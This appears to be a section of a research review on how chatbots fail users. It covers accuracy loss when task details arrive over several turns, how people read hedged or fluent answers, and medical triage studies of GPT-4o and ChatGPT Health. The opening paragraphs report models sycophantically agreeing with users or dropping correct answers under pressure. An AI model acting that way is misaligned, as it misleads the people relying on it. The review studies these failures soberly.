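Most of the experiments described so far used single messages, but a real user can repeat a claim or dispute a correction. Earlier studies reviewed by Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models change correct answers under social pressure. Their own results suggest that the rest of the conversation also affects how readily models agree. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points. An earlier conversation that revealed personal details also raised it, even when the details belonged to someone else. A long impersonal text lowered it slightly, so the extra length did not cause the increases.

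These conversations show that personal context encourages agreement. They were fixed in advance and no simulated user argued back, so they don't show how many objections it takes to make a model abandon a correct answer.

### When details arrive one at a time

Conversation can lower accuracy even when the user says nothing false. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split 600 complete tasks, in areas such as programming, mathematics and summarising, into pieces. In one task, the simulated user asked how long Jay would need to prepare for a snowball fight, then revealed, one message at a time, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours. The correct answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

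The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores were 39% lower on average when the details arrived over several messages than when the models received the whole task at once. The models kept 95% of their original performance when all the pieces came in a single message, so the rewording did not explain the drop.

The researchers ran every task ten times to learn what kind of failure this was. They measured a model's best work by the 90th percentile of its scores, and its unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The best work got 16% worse, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but much less consistently. They tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early, and then build on it even after the user had supplied information that contradicted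 it.

Splitting a task into just two messages caused the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A final message that repeated every detail raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, but it scored 93% when given the whole task at the start. The earlier messages evidently still lowered its score even when the last one contained all the information.

Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team later found an average loss of 33% in models from GPT-5 onward, and some lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, reported losses in five models on a similar set of tasks:

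- 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna
- 16.4 for Grok 4.5
- 19.3 for GPT-4o
- 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2
- 22.4 for Qwen3-14B.

These are points on a 100-point scale, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentages above. By the same calculation, GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the 2025 study, compared with the 19 that Li and colleagues found. Differences in method therefore account for some of the apparent progress. But GPT-5.6 Luna also lost less than GPT-4o within the same study, which suggests that some of the progress is real.

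The simulated users may make the problem look worse than it is. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that they are unrealistically passive, because they never correct a model's wrong assumption. A real person who saw "three hours" might mention the melting at once. But simulated users also eventually supply everything the model needs and never change their minds, and Laban suspects that real conversations go worse.

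*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on 238 series of questions and follow-ups from actual patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. This evidence is harder to interpret because patients' later questions may be more difficult, and the comparison doesn't separate that from the effect of the conversation.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models' own earlier replies cause the losses. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write the final reply again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, but individual results changed much more, in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong result, the replacement corrected 51% of the failures and turned 15% of the successes into failures, though some failures might have been corrected on a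 second attempt anyway. It helped all five models with tasks that involved calling software functions, but made four of them worse at programming, where an earlier draft may contain useful work.

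## Can people tell which answers are wrong?

People who ask a chatbot a question usually see only the text of the answer. Unless they check elsewhere, they can catch an error only if they know something about the subject or notice signs of doubt in the wording. Those signs help only if models hedge where they are likely to be wrong and readers respond to the hedging.

### What a model's words reveal

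Hedges track accuracy if hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. They are faithful if they match the model's own uncertainty, which researchers can estimate from internal probabilities or from how often repeated attempts disagree. A model's hedges can have one of these qualities without the other. Suppose a model gives the same wrong year for a treaty in all ten attempts. Stating that year plainly would be faithful, because the model shows no sign of uncertainty, but it would still mislead the reader. If the model gave five different years in ten attempts, a plain statement would hide its uncertainty, and better wording would fix this problem but not the first.

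To compare words with probabilities, researchers must place phrases on a scale. Tao and colleagues had a language model write 50 sentences that gave the same answer to a question, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to a refusal to reply. People then annotated the expressions. These scales are approximate because native speakers often take a single phrase to cover a wide range of probabilities.

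The certainty that early models expressed in words often didn't match how likely their answers were to be correct. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reviews work by Mielke and colleagues, who found that models often wrote phrases such as "Obviously" and "I'm not sure, but", and that these phrases were poorly calibrated. Another team taught GPT-3 to express its certainty in words, but these were also poorly calibrated, especially when they suggested high certainty.

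Asking a model for its confidence as a percentage gives people more help in judging whether an answer is right. *Methods to Estimate Large Language Model Confidence* (2023) tested GPT-4 on 191 descriptions of medical cases. The model's most common diagnosis over repeated attempts was right 42% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 69%. Confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 64% for incorrect ones, so the percentages were somewhat useful for telling them apart (an AUROC of 0.71), even though they were much too high. Agreement between 11 attempts was a slightly better guide, with an AUROC of 0.77. When all 11 agreed, the diagnosis was right nearly 75% of the time, and when only two or three agreed, it was never right.

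By contrast, the unprompted wording that Sadi and colleagues studied in 2026 had an AUROC of only 0.56. The models and questions were different, so the gap is only suggestive. A fairer test would use the same answers to compare how well the model's probabilities identify the wrong ones with how well readers can identify them from the wording.

### The reader's confidence and the model's

In the first experiment of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 people in the United States each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with the explanations it gave by default, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities. They call the difference between people's calibration error and the model's the calibration gap, and the difference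 in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones the discrimination gap.

To illustrate the two gaps, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 55 right. It is 75% confident in 50 of the answers, of which 40 are right, and 35% confident in the other 50, of which 15 are right. Its confidence is off by 5 points in each group, so its expected calibration error is 0.05. A reader finds every explanation equally convincing and gives each answer an 80% chance of being correct. The reader's calibration error is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25, so the calibration gap is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. If ties count as half, the model's AUROC is 0.75 and the reader's is 0.50, so the discrimination gap is 0.25.

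The real results were not far from this.

| Model and type of question | AUROC of the model's internal confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance, although the models had a usable signal. Readers' calibration was also worse than the models' in all three tests, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they were overconfident. (The paper calls the third model GPT-4o, but its methods section gives the version as GPT-4o mini.)

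Part of that overconfidence comes from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident whatever they read. The discrimination gap is better evidence, because a reader who adds 20 points to every estimate still ranks the answers in the same order.

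The way the researchers obtained the explanations may also matter. For multiple-choice questions, the model chose its answer in response to one prompt and explained it in response to another. A request to justify a chosen answer invites assertive prose, perhaps more than an ordinary question does. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that even without such a request, a model that has generated an answer goes on to generate text that fits it. They also suggest that training on human preferences rewards long, convincing explanations. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possible causes.

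On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after reading the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, less often than the model, which was right on 39% of those questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers. With GPT-3.5, their calibration error was 0.29, the same as everyone else's.

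### Longer answers and better-matched hedges

Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations and showed them to another 179 people. They instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and produced each version in three lengths. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and the certainty phrase, in about nine words.

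For all three models, readers were least confident in answers worded as unsure and most confident in answers worded as sure. They were also more confident in longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them identify errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version. Both are close to chance, which is unsurprising because the researchers assigned the hedges without regard to the model's actual confidence.

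Length is a poor guide to accuracy. In the 2023 test of GPT-4 on medical cases, wrong answers were about 1% longer than right ones, too small a difference for readers to use. In the Phare experiments, some models accepted more false claims when told to be brief, but readers may also be a little less inclined to believe a short reply.

The researchers then asked what would happen if the hedges matched the model's internal confidence. Under their rule, the model would say it was not sure when its confidence was below a lower cut-off, sure when it was above an upper one, and somewhat sure in between. They applied the rule to the ratings they had already collected, keeping only those where the randomly assigned phrase matched the one the rule would have chosen.

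In this simulation, readers' calibration improved substantially, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models. This is good evidence that the default wording left out information readers could have used. But nobody in the study had used a chatbot whose hedges were dependable. People who did might learn to pay more attention to the hedges, or they might see "I'm somewhat sure" so often that they stopped noticing it.

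Participants' own answers did not improve, even when the hedges matched. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. Outside the laboratory, a doubtful reader can look the answer up, so the benefit of a good hedge depends partly on whether they do.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Small differences in phrasing can change how readers react. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it. These are some of the results.

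| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The published percentages shown here are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance, but the difference between "not sure" and "sure" is too large to be chance. People relied on answers worded "I would answer it's" about two-thirds of the time, even though the phrase expresses no particular certainty.

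People in that task had little besides the phrase to judge by. Kim and colleagues put hedges into full answers with linked sources, which is closer to how people encounter them. In September 2023 they recruited 404 people in the United States and asked each one eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any source they liked. One group got no AI answers. The other three groups saw answers from a fictional search assistant, based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight answers were wrong.

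One of these three groups saw answers with no added hedges. For the second, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right.

| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
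|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Participant's answer was correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | n/a | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Confidence in own final answer (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.30 | 4.27 | 4.34 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by 9 points. The changes with impersonal hedges were in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance. Kim and colleagues reasonably conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects, but neither agreement nor accuracy differed significantly when they compared the two kinds of hedge directly. The clearest difference was that people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again.

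People who saw unhedged AI answers were right about 64% of the time, compared with about 74% for people without AI, but both groups were about equally sure of their final answers (see the last row of the table).

A further analysis suggests that the two kinds of hedge work differently. The figures below show how often participants answered correctly when the AI was wrong.

| | This answer had no hedge | This answer had a hedge |
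|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 33.0% | n/a |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 32.8% | 48.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 43.6% | 52.0% |

Impersonal hedges seem to have affected only the answers they were attached to. People who saw first-person hedges also did better on wrong answers that had no hedge, perhaps because "I'm not sure" made them wary of the whole system. In their explanations, they blamed the AI's limitations more often than those who saw impersonal hedges (20.7% against 7.4%), who were more likely to blame conflicting information or a hard question. This analysis was exploratory, so the pattern needs a proper test.

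If this holds up, designers face a tradeoff, because general wariness helps when half the answers are wrong but would do more harm with a more accurate system. When the AI was right, an impersonal hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 11.7 points, from 94.8% to 83.1%. When it was wrong, the hedge raised accuracy by 15.2 points. On those figures, adding impersonal hedges at random does more good than harm only if at least 43% of the answers are wrong, compared with 26% for first-person hedges. A hedge that appeared mostly on wrong answers would do much better, so calibration matters more than whether the hedge is in the first person.

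Even when the AI's wrong answers were hedged, people who saw them did worse on those questions than people without AI, who got 64.7% of them right.

### Advice in place of "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer, and having an answer available may make them less willing to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants also had access to a language model, Step 3.5 Flash.

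The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong. Three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The experiments therefore show what people do when an assistant offers a plausible wrong answer, not how often AI misleads people.

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time with access to it. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested whether money made a difference. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

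| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In experiments 2 and 3, participants decided whether to consult the AI. In experiment 4, its answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, and the results were similar. Across the three experiments, people with AI and no money at stake were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without AI.

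Only experiment 2 measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it when no money was at stake, and 37.7 and 73.5 when money was at stake. More people declined to answer in the group without AI, and they presumably reported low confidence, but this can't explain much of the difference. With no money at stake, even if all of them had reported zero, the rest of that group would have averaged only about 36.

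The fall in accuracy was partly built into the design, since relying on an assistant that is nearly always wrong can only do harm. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because its advice was usually wrong. But the participants had little way of knowing that. Someone who has found chatbots helpful with trivia has some reason to trust one about a film, and the mistake may have been assuming that it would know such minor details.

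The researchers suggest that people set themselves a lower threshold for answering when they have a fluent answer in front of them. Their data fit a simpler explanation at least as well. With 10 cents to win or lose, answering pays when the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI advice put their confidence at about 74 on average, so answering was consistent with what they believed. Their threshold need not have moved at all if the advice had simply made them too confident. (People without AI also guessed a great deal. With an average confidence of 38, they still answered about four questions in five.)

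The difference matters for remedies, because a reminder that it is fine to say "I don't know" would do little for someone who feels sure. Having money at stake helped somewhat. Participants who could choose consulted the AI less often (in experiment 3, 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3), and people with AI gave more correct answers. They still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but it didn't in any of the three experiments.

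These results agree with earlier work by Shaw and Nave (2026), which Marcoccia and colleagues describe. Shaw and Nave secretly varied the accuracy of an AI assistant and found that people who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. Neither incentives nor time pressure removed the effect. No one has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the assistant is usually right.

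### Fluent and friendly errors

Readers may also take good writing as a sign of accurate information. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that the university's communication researchers found that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

Equal ratings don't show that users missed the errors. If eloquence raised the ratings and errors made no difference, the eloquent system should have been rated higher. The tie suggests either that the errors lowered its ratings about as much as its eloquence raised them, or that neither mattered much. Ratings also don't measure reliance, since someone can find an answer credible and still check it before acting. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to use user ratings to identify accurate systems.

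A conversational manner seems to have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State. People trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was what the researchers called "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar explain that people tend to assume machines lack human intuition and judgement, which they call the negative machine heuristic, and that a chatty style weakens this assumption and some useful scepticism with it. Sundar adds that a conversational reply seems tailored to the user's question.

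Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm made it less accurate. This is more worrying because Liao and Sundar's results suggest that people may be slower to doubt a model that talks like a person. However, warmth and a conversational style are not quite the same thing, and neither study measured both effects.

### Checking, stakes and repeated use

People who doubt an answer can usually check it, but having an answer makes them less likely to do so. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 92.9% of people without AI searched the web themselves, compared with 19.1% of those who saw unhedged AI answers. Many in the second group said they had relied on the links in the AI's answer instead, but they may have overstated this. Across the three AI groups, participants said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, but the researchers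 recorded clicks for only 31% to 35%. One participant said that if a link's title agreed with the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

Offering a way to check is therefore not enough. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of what appears to be Liao and Sundar's experiment, says there were 477 participants. It reports that only an actual fact check protected people from the false advice, and that only about half of them used it.

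Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the short answers, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not track whether people consulted other sources. Their results may therefore understate how well people can spot wrong answers at home with a search engine. But participants who know that researchers are studying their answers may also take more care than someone with a passing question.

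The stakes were also low. Ten cents a question changed people's behaviour a little, and an illness or a tax bill might change it more. People may be worse at judging answers when they badly want one to be true. Kim and colleagues used medical questions but acknowledge that people might act differently when asking about their own symptoms.

Almost all of these tasks took place in a single session, while many people use the same chatbot for months. They could learn which subjects it handles badly, but only if they discover its mistakes. Someone who accepts a wrong detail about a film may never find out. A long run of correct answers also gives people good reason to stop checking. The experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Marcoccia and colleagues could not show this because their assistants were wrong at least half the time.

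Rare errors are harder to find, even for a reader who stays alert. Suppose a chatbot gets 50 answers in 1,000 wrong, and a reader becomes suspicious of 38% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that people could tell right answers from wrong ones about this well. The reader would be suspicious of 19 wrong answers and 190 right ones. That is 11 checks for every error found, which few people would keep up for long, and the reader would still miss 31 of the 50 errors.

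Participants in these experiments mostly judged answers to questions that researchers had written, which is a more important gap for everyday phrasing. People who write their own questions sometimes have an advantage. Someone who asks about "the election" will probably notice an answer about the wrong country, because they know which country they meant. But they are at a disadvantage if their question contains a false belief and the chatbot agrees with it. An answer that contradicts the belief gives them a reason to check it, while a sycophantic answer confirms the mistake. The sycophantic answer is also unlikely to include a hedge, and the user is unlikely to expect one.

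## What happens when people ask chatbots about their health?

More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI figures reported in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). People with symptoms may not know which details matter and can easily leave out the one a doctor would ask about first. Unlike most of the experiments on reliance, a University of Oxford trial let members of the public write their own messages and act on the replies.

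### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read a description of a patient, imagined being that person and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

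Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web) or a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group completed 600 cases, with no more than two per person.

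The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios, without a human in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
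| Participant chose the best course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the models named one about a third of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The paper's abstract describes the chatbot users only as "no better than the control group", which understates this result.

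The chatbot groups and the control group did about equally well at choosing a course of action, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. Choosing the right course of action matters more for safety than naming the condition, because someone who goes to hospital without knowing what is wrong can still get treatment. The models themselves were also weakest at this task. Even when given every detail, they chose the best course of action only 56.3% of the time, so a participant who told the chatbot everything and followed its advice exactly would still often have chosen wrongly.

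Part of the drop from 94.9% may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists several has more chances of a match.

### From an incomplete message to a wrong decision

Relevant conditions were lost at two stages. With GPT-4o, the share of cases that included a relevant condition was 29 percentage points lower in conversations with participants than when the model worked alone. The share was at least another 31 points lower in the participants' final answers.

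To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

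The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

In one example, two participants were given the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency between very similar messages. However, only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic sign of this kind of bleed. The first participant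 left out this important detail, so the messages differed in more than wording. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because the symptoms the first participant reported can also mean meningitis.

Several things have to go wrong before an incomplete message harms someone, and the trial measured only some of them.

| Step | What the trial measured |
|---|---|
| The user leaves out information | 16 of 30 first messages were incomplete |
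| The model gives wrong advice | 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant |
| The wording gives no sign of doubt | Not measured |
| The user misreads or ignores good advice | Relevant conditions came up in 66% to 73% of conversations but in under 34.5% of final answers |
| The patient comes to harm | Not measured, since the patients were imaginary |

On the fourth step, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. This fits the earlier finding that readers can barely tell right answers from wrong ones by their wording. The trial did not record how often the models hedged, but one participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

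The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not the wording of the messages. The trial can therefore show what happened when people used a chatbot instead of their usual sources, but it can't show how many mistakes a complete first message would have prevented.

### Simulated patients did not behave like real ones

Trials with people are slow, so researchers often have a language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tested this in 300 conversations with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the human results.

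The simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in either all ten attempts or none. Their scores also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. If human scores had risen in step with simulated ones, the slope between them would have been close to 1. It was between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing the course of action, and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because each model had only ten scenarios.

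In the Oxford trial, simulated users made the chatbots look more helpful than they were. This is a reason for caution about any experiment with simulated users, including the work by Laban and Hayashi on details given one at a time.

### A test of ChatGPT Health

All three models date from 2024, so the findings may not apply to newer ones. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will score higher on medical tests but doubt that users will necessarily benefit. A better model could help by asking for missing details or explaining its advice more clearly, and studies of newer models offer some evidence of whether this happens.

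The best-known of these studies, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), tested ChatGPT Health on triage, or judging how urgently a patient needs care. OpenAI launched the service on 7 January 2026. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, with and without test results and examination findings. They put each version to the service in 16 variations, which gave 960 responses. These were the results for the half of the scenarios that had a single correct level of care.

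| Correct level of care | Right | Too little urgency | Too much urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |

The service undertriaged 51.6% of the emergencies, advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they needed to go to hospital. It overtriaged 64.8% of the nonurgent cases, mostly by one level, and sent none of them to an emergency department.

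The figure for emergencies comes from 64 responses about only two illnesses. Asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and the other five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified the warning signs but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses. Across all six illnesses, the error rate was 17%. Pulse Today's headline, *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*, therefore overstates the result.

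ChatGPT Health overtriaged 95.3% of the nonurgent cases when the message left out test results, compared with 34.4% when it included them. The model evidently became more cautious when it had less information. That seems sensible, since someone with a sore throat and no test for a bacterial infection arguably has a better reason to see a doctor than someone whose test was negative. But the researchers did not change the answer key when they removed the test results.

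In borderline cases, where two levels of care were acceptable, the researchers sometimes added that friends or family had played down the symptoms. These statements raised the share of responses with shifted advice from 3.3% to 13.3%. A slim majority of the shifts (21 of 40) were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the shifted advice was still acceptable. In clear-cut cases, the statements had no significant effect.

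More troublingly, an irrelevant detail switched off a safety feature when a patient reported suicidal thoughts. A banner with details of a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when the same message also contained normal laboratory results, which don't indicate the risk of suicide.

### How much depends on the format

According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the prompts required ChatGPT Health to answer with a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. Few patients would write such a message. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this way of prompting affected the results. They gave six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude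 Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one version of each of the 60 original cases, and varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer. Two AI judges converted the free-text answers into letters.

| Message | Answer | Acceptable advice, all cases | Undertriage, emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
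| Patient's wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

A patient's wording did not lower the models' scores when they had to answer with a letter. The combination closest to real use, a patient's wording and a free-text answer, had the lowest overall score and the most undertriage. But every free-text answer counted as undertriage was only one level of urgency too low. For the patient with possible ketoacidosis, a typical reply advised checking glucose and ketones now, seeing a doctor today, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scale has no option for "today", so the judges often scored such advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician reviewed 23 of the free-text answers and considered 20 safe.

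Fraile Navarro and colleagues are right that 51.6% is not a stable error rate. But they have not shown that ChatGPT Health is safe, because they work in Australia and could not test it there. A conditional plan also requires a sick person to do several things correctly. In an earlier version of their paper, they argued that natural conversation largely removed the problem, but they withdrew that claim when the results above suggested otherwise.

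Results from other tests of recent models vary widely with the illness and the scoring. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 recognised all 28 emergencies but chose the right level of urgency in under half of all cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. These percentages are rough because they are based on 50 high-risk responses per model.

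### Do newer models ask before they advise?

In all these tests, the model received one message and gave one answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of free-text answers gave advice that depended on information missing from the message, and 37% asked the patient a question, but the test ended before the patient could reply.

*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tests how models respond as a patient reveals more information. The researchers built 500 cases from medical dialogues and consultations, and each case gives the patient's information in up to three stages. At each stage, the model should ask for more information, suggest self-care, or recommend either non-urgent or urgent care. The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 269 of these stages. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so 19.0% of the time.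 Instructing them to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The models' most common mistake was recommending non-urgent care too early.

With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed fewer urgent cases (9.8% instead of 15.7%), but it also recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases that did not yet call for it, up from 43.1%.

The 19.0% figure probably understates how often models ask questions, because each reply received a single label even if it contained both advice and questions. When a user wrote "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT-5.5 gave self-care advice, then a long list of warning signs and finally several questions, though a dizzy person may not read that far. The benchmark also limited replies to 300 tokens, which could have cut off questions at the end. This limit may have affected 14.3% of the replies the models wrote without the instruction. GPT-5.5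 itself drafted the cases and labelled the replies, although people checked the doubtful cases and a sample of the labels.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) discuss the order in which chatbots give advice and ask questions in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. They use "preformulation gap" to mean the difference between a vague or misleading complaint and a description a clinician could use. Doctors close this gap by taking a history, but most medical tests of AI start after someone has already closed it.

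The researchers wrote four cases that open with short, sometimes misspelt messages. One patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentions insulin-treated diabetes, a skipped dose and abnormal breathing, which together suggest ketoacidosis. In July 2026, the researchers ran each case once on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the models were instructed to ask the most important questions first, none of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice.

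The opening message seems to have strongly affected the replies. All three models answered "chest hurt" with emergency warnings and questions. When the patient suggested food poisoning, they gave advice for food poisoning, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply. Even with the instruction, only one of the three asked about either. The instruction therefore changed the order of the conversation more reliably than it led the models to uncover the decisive fact.

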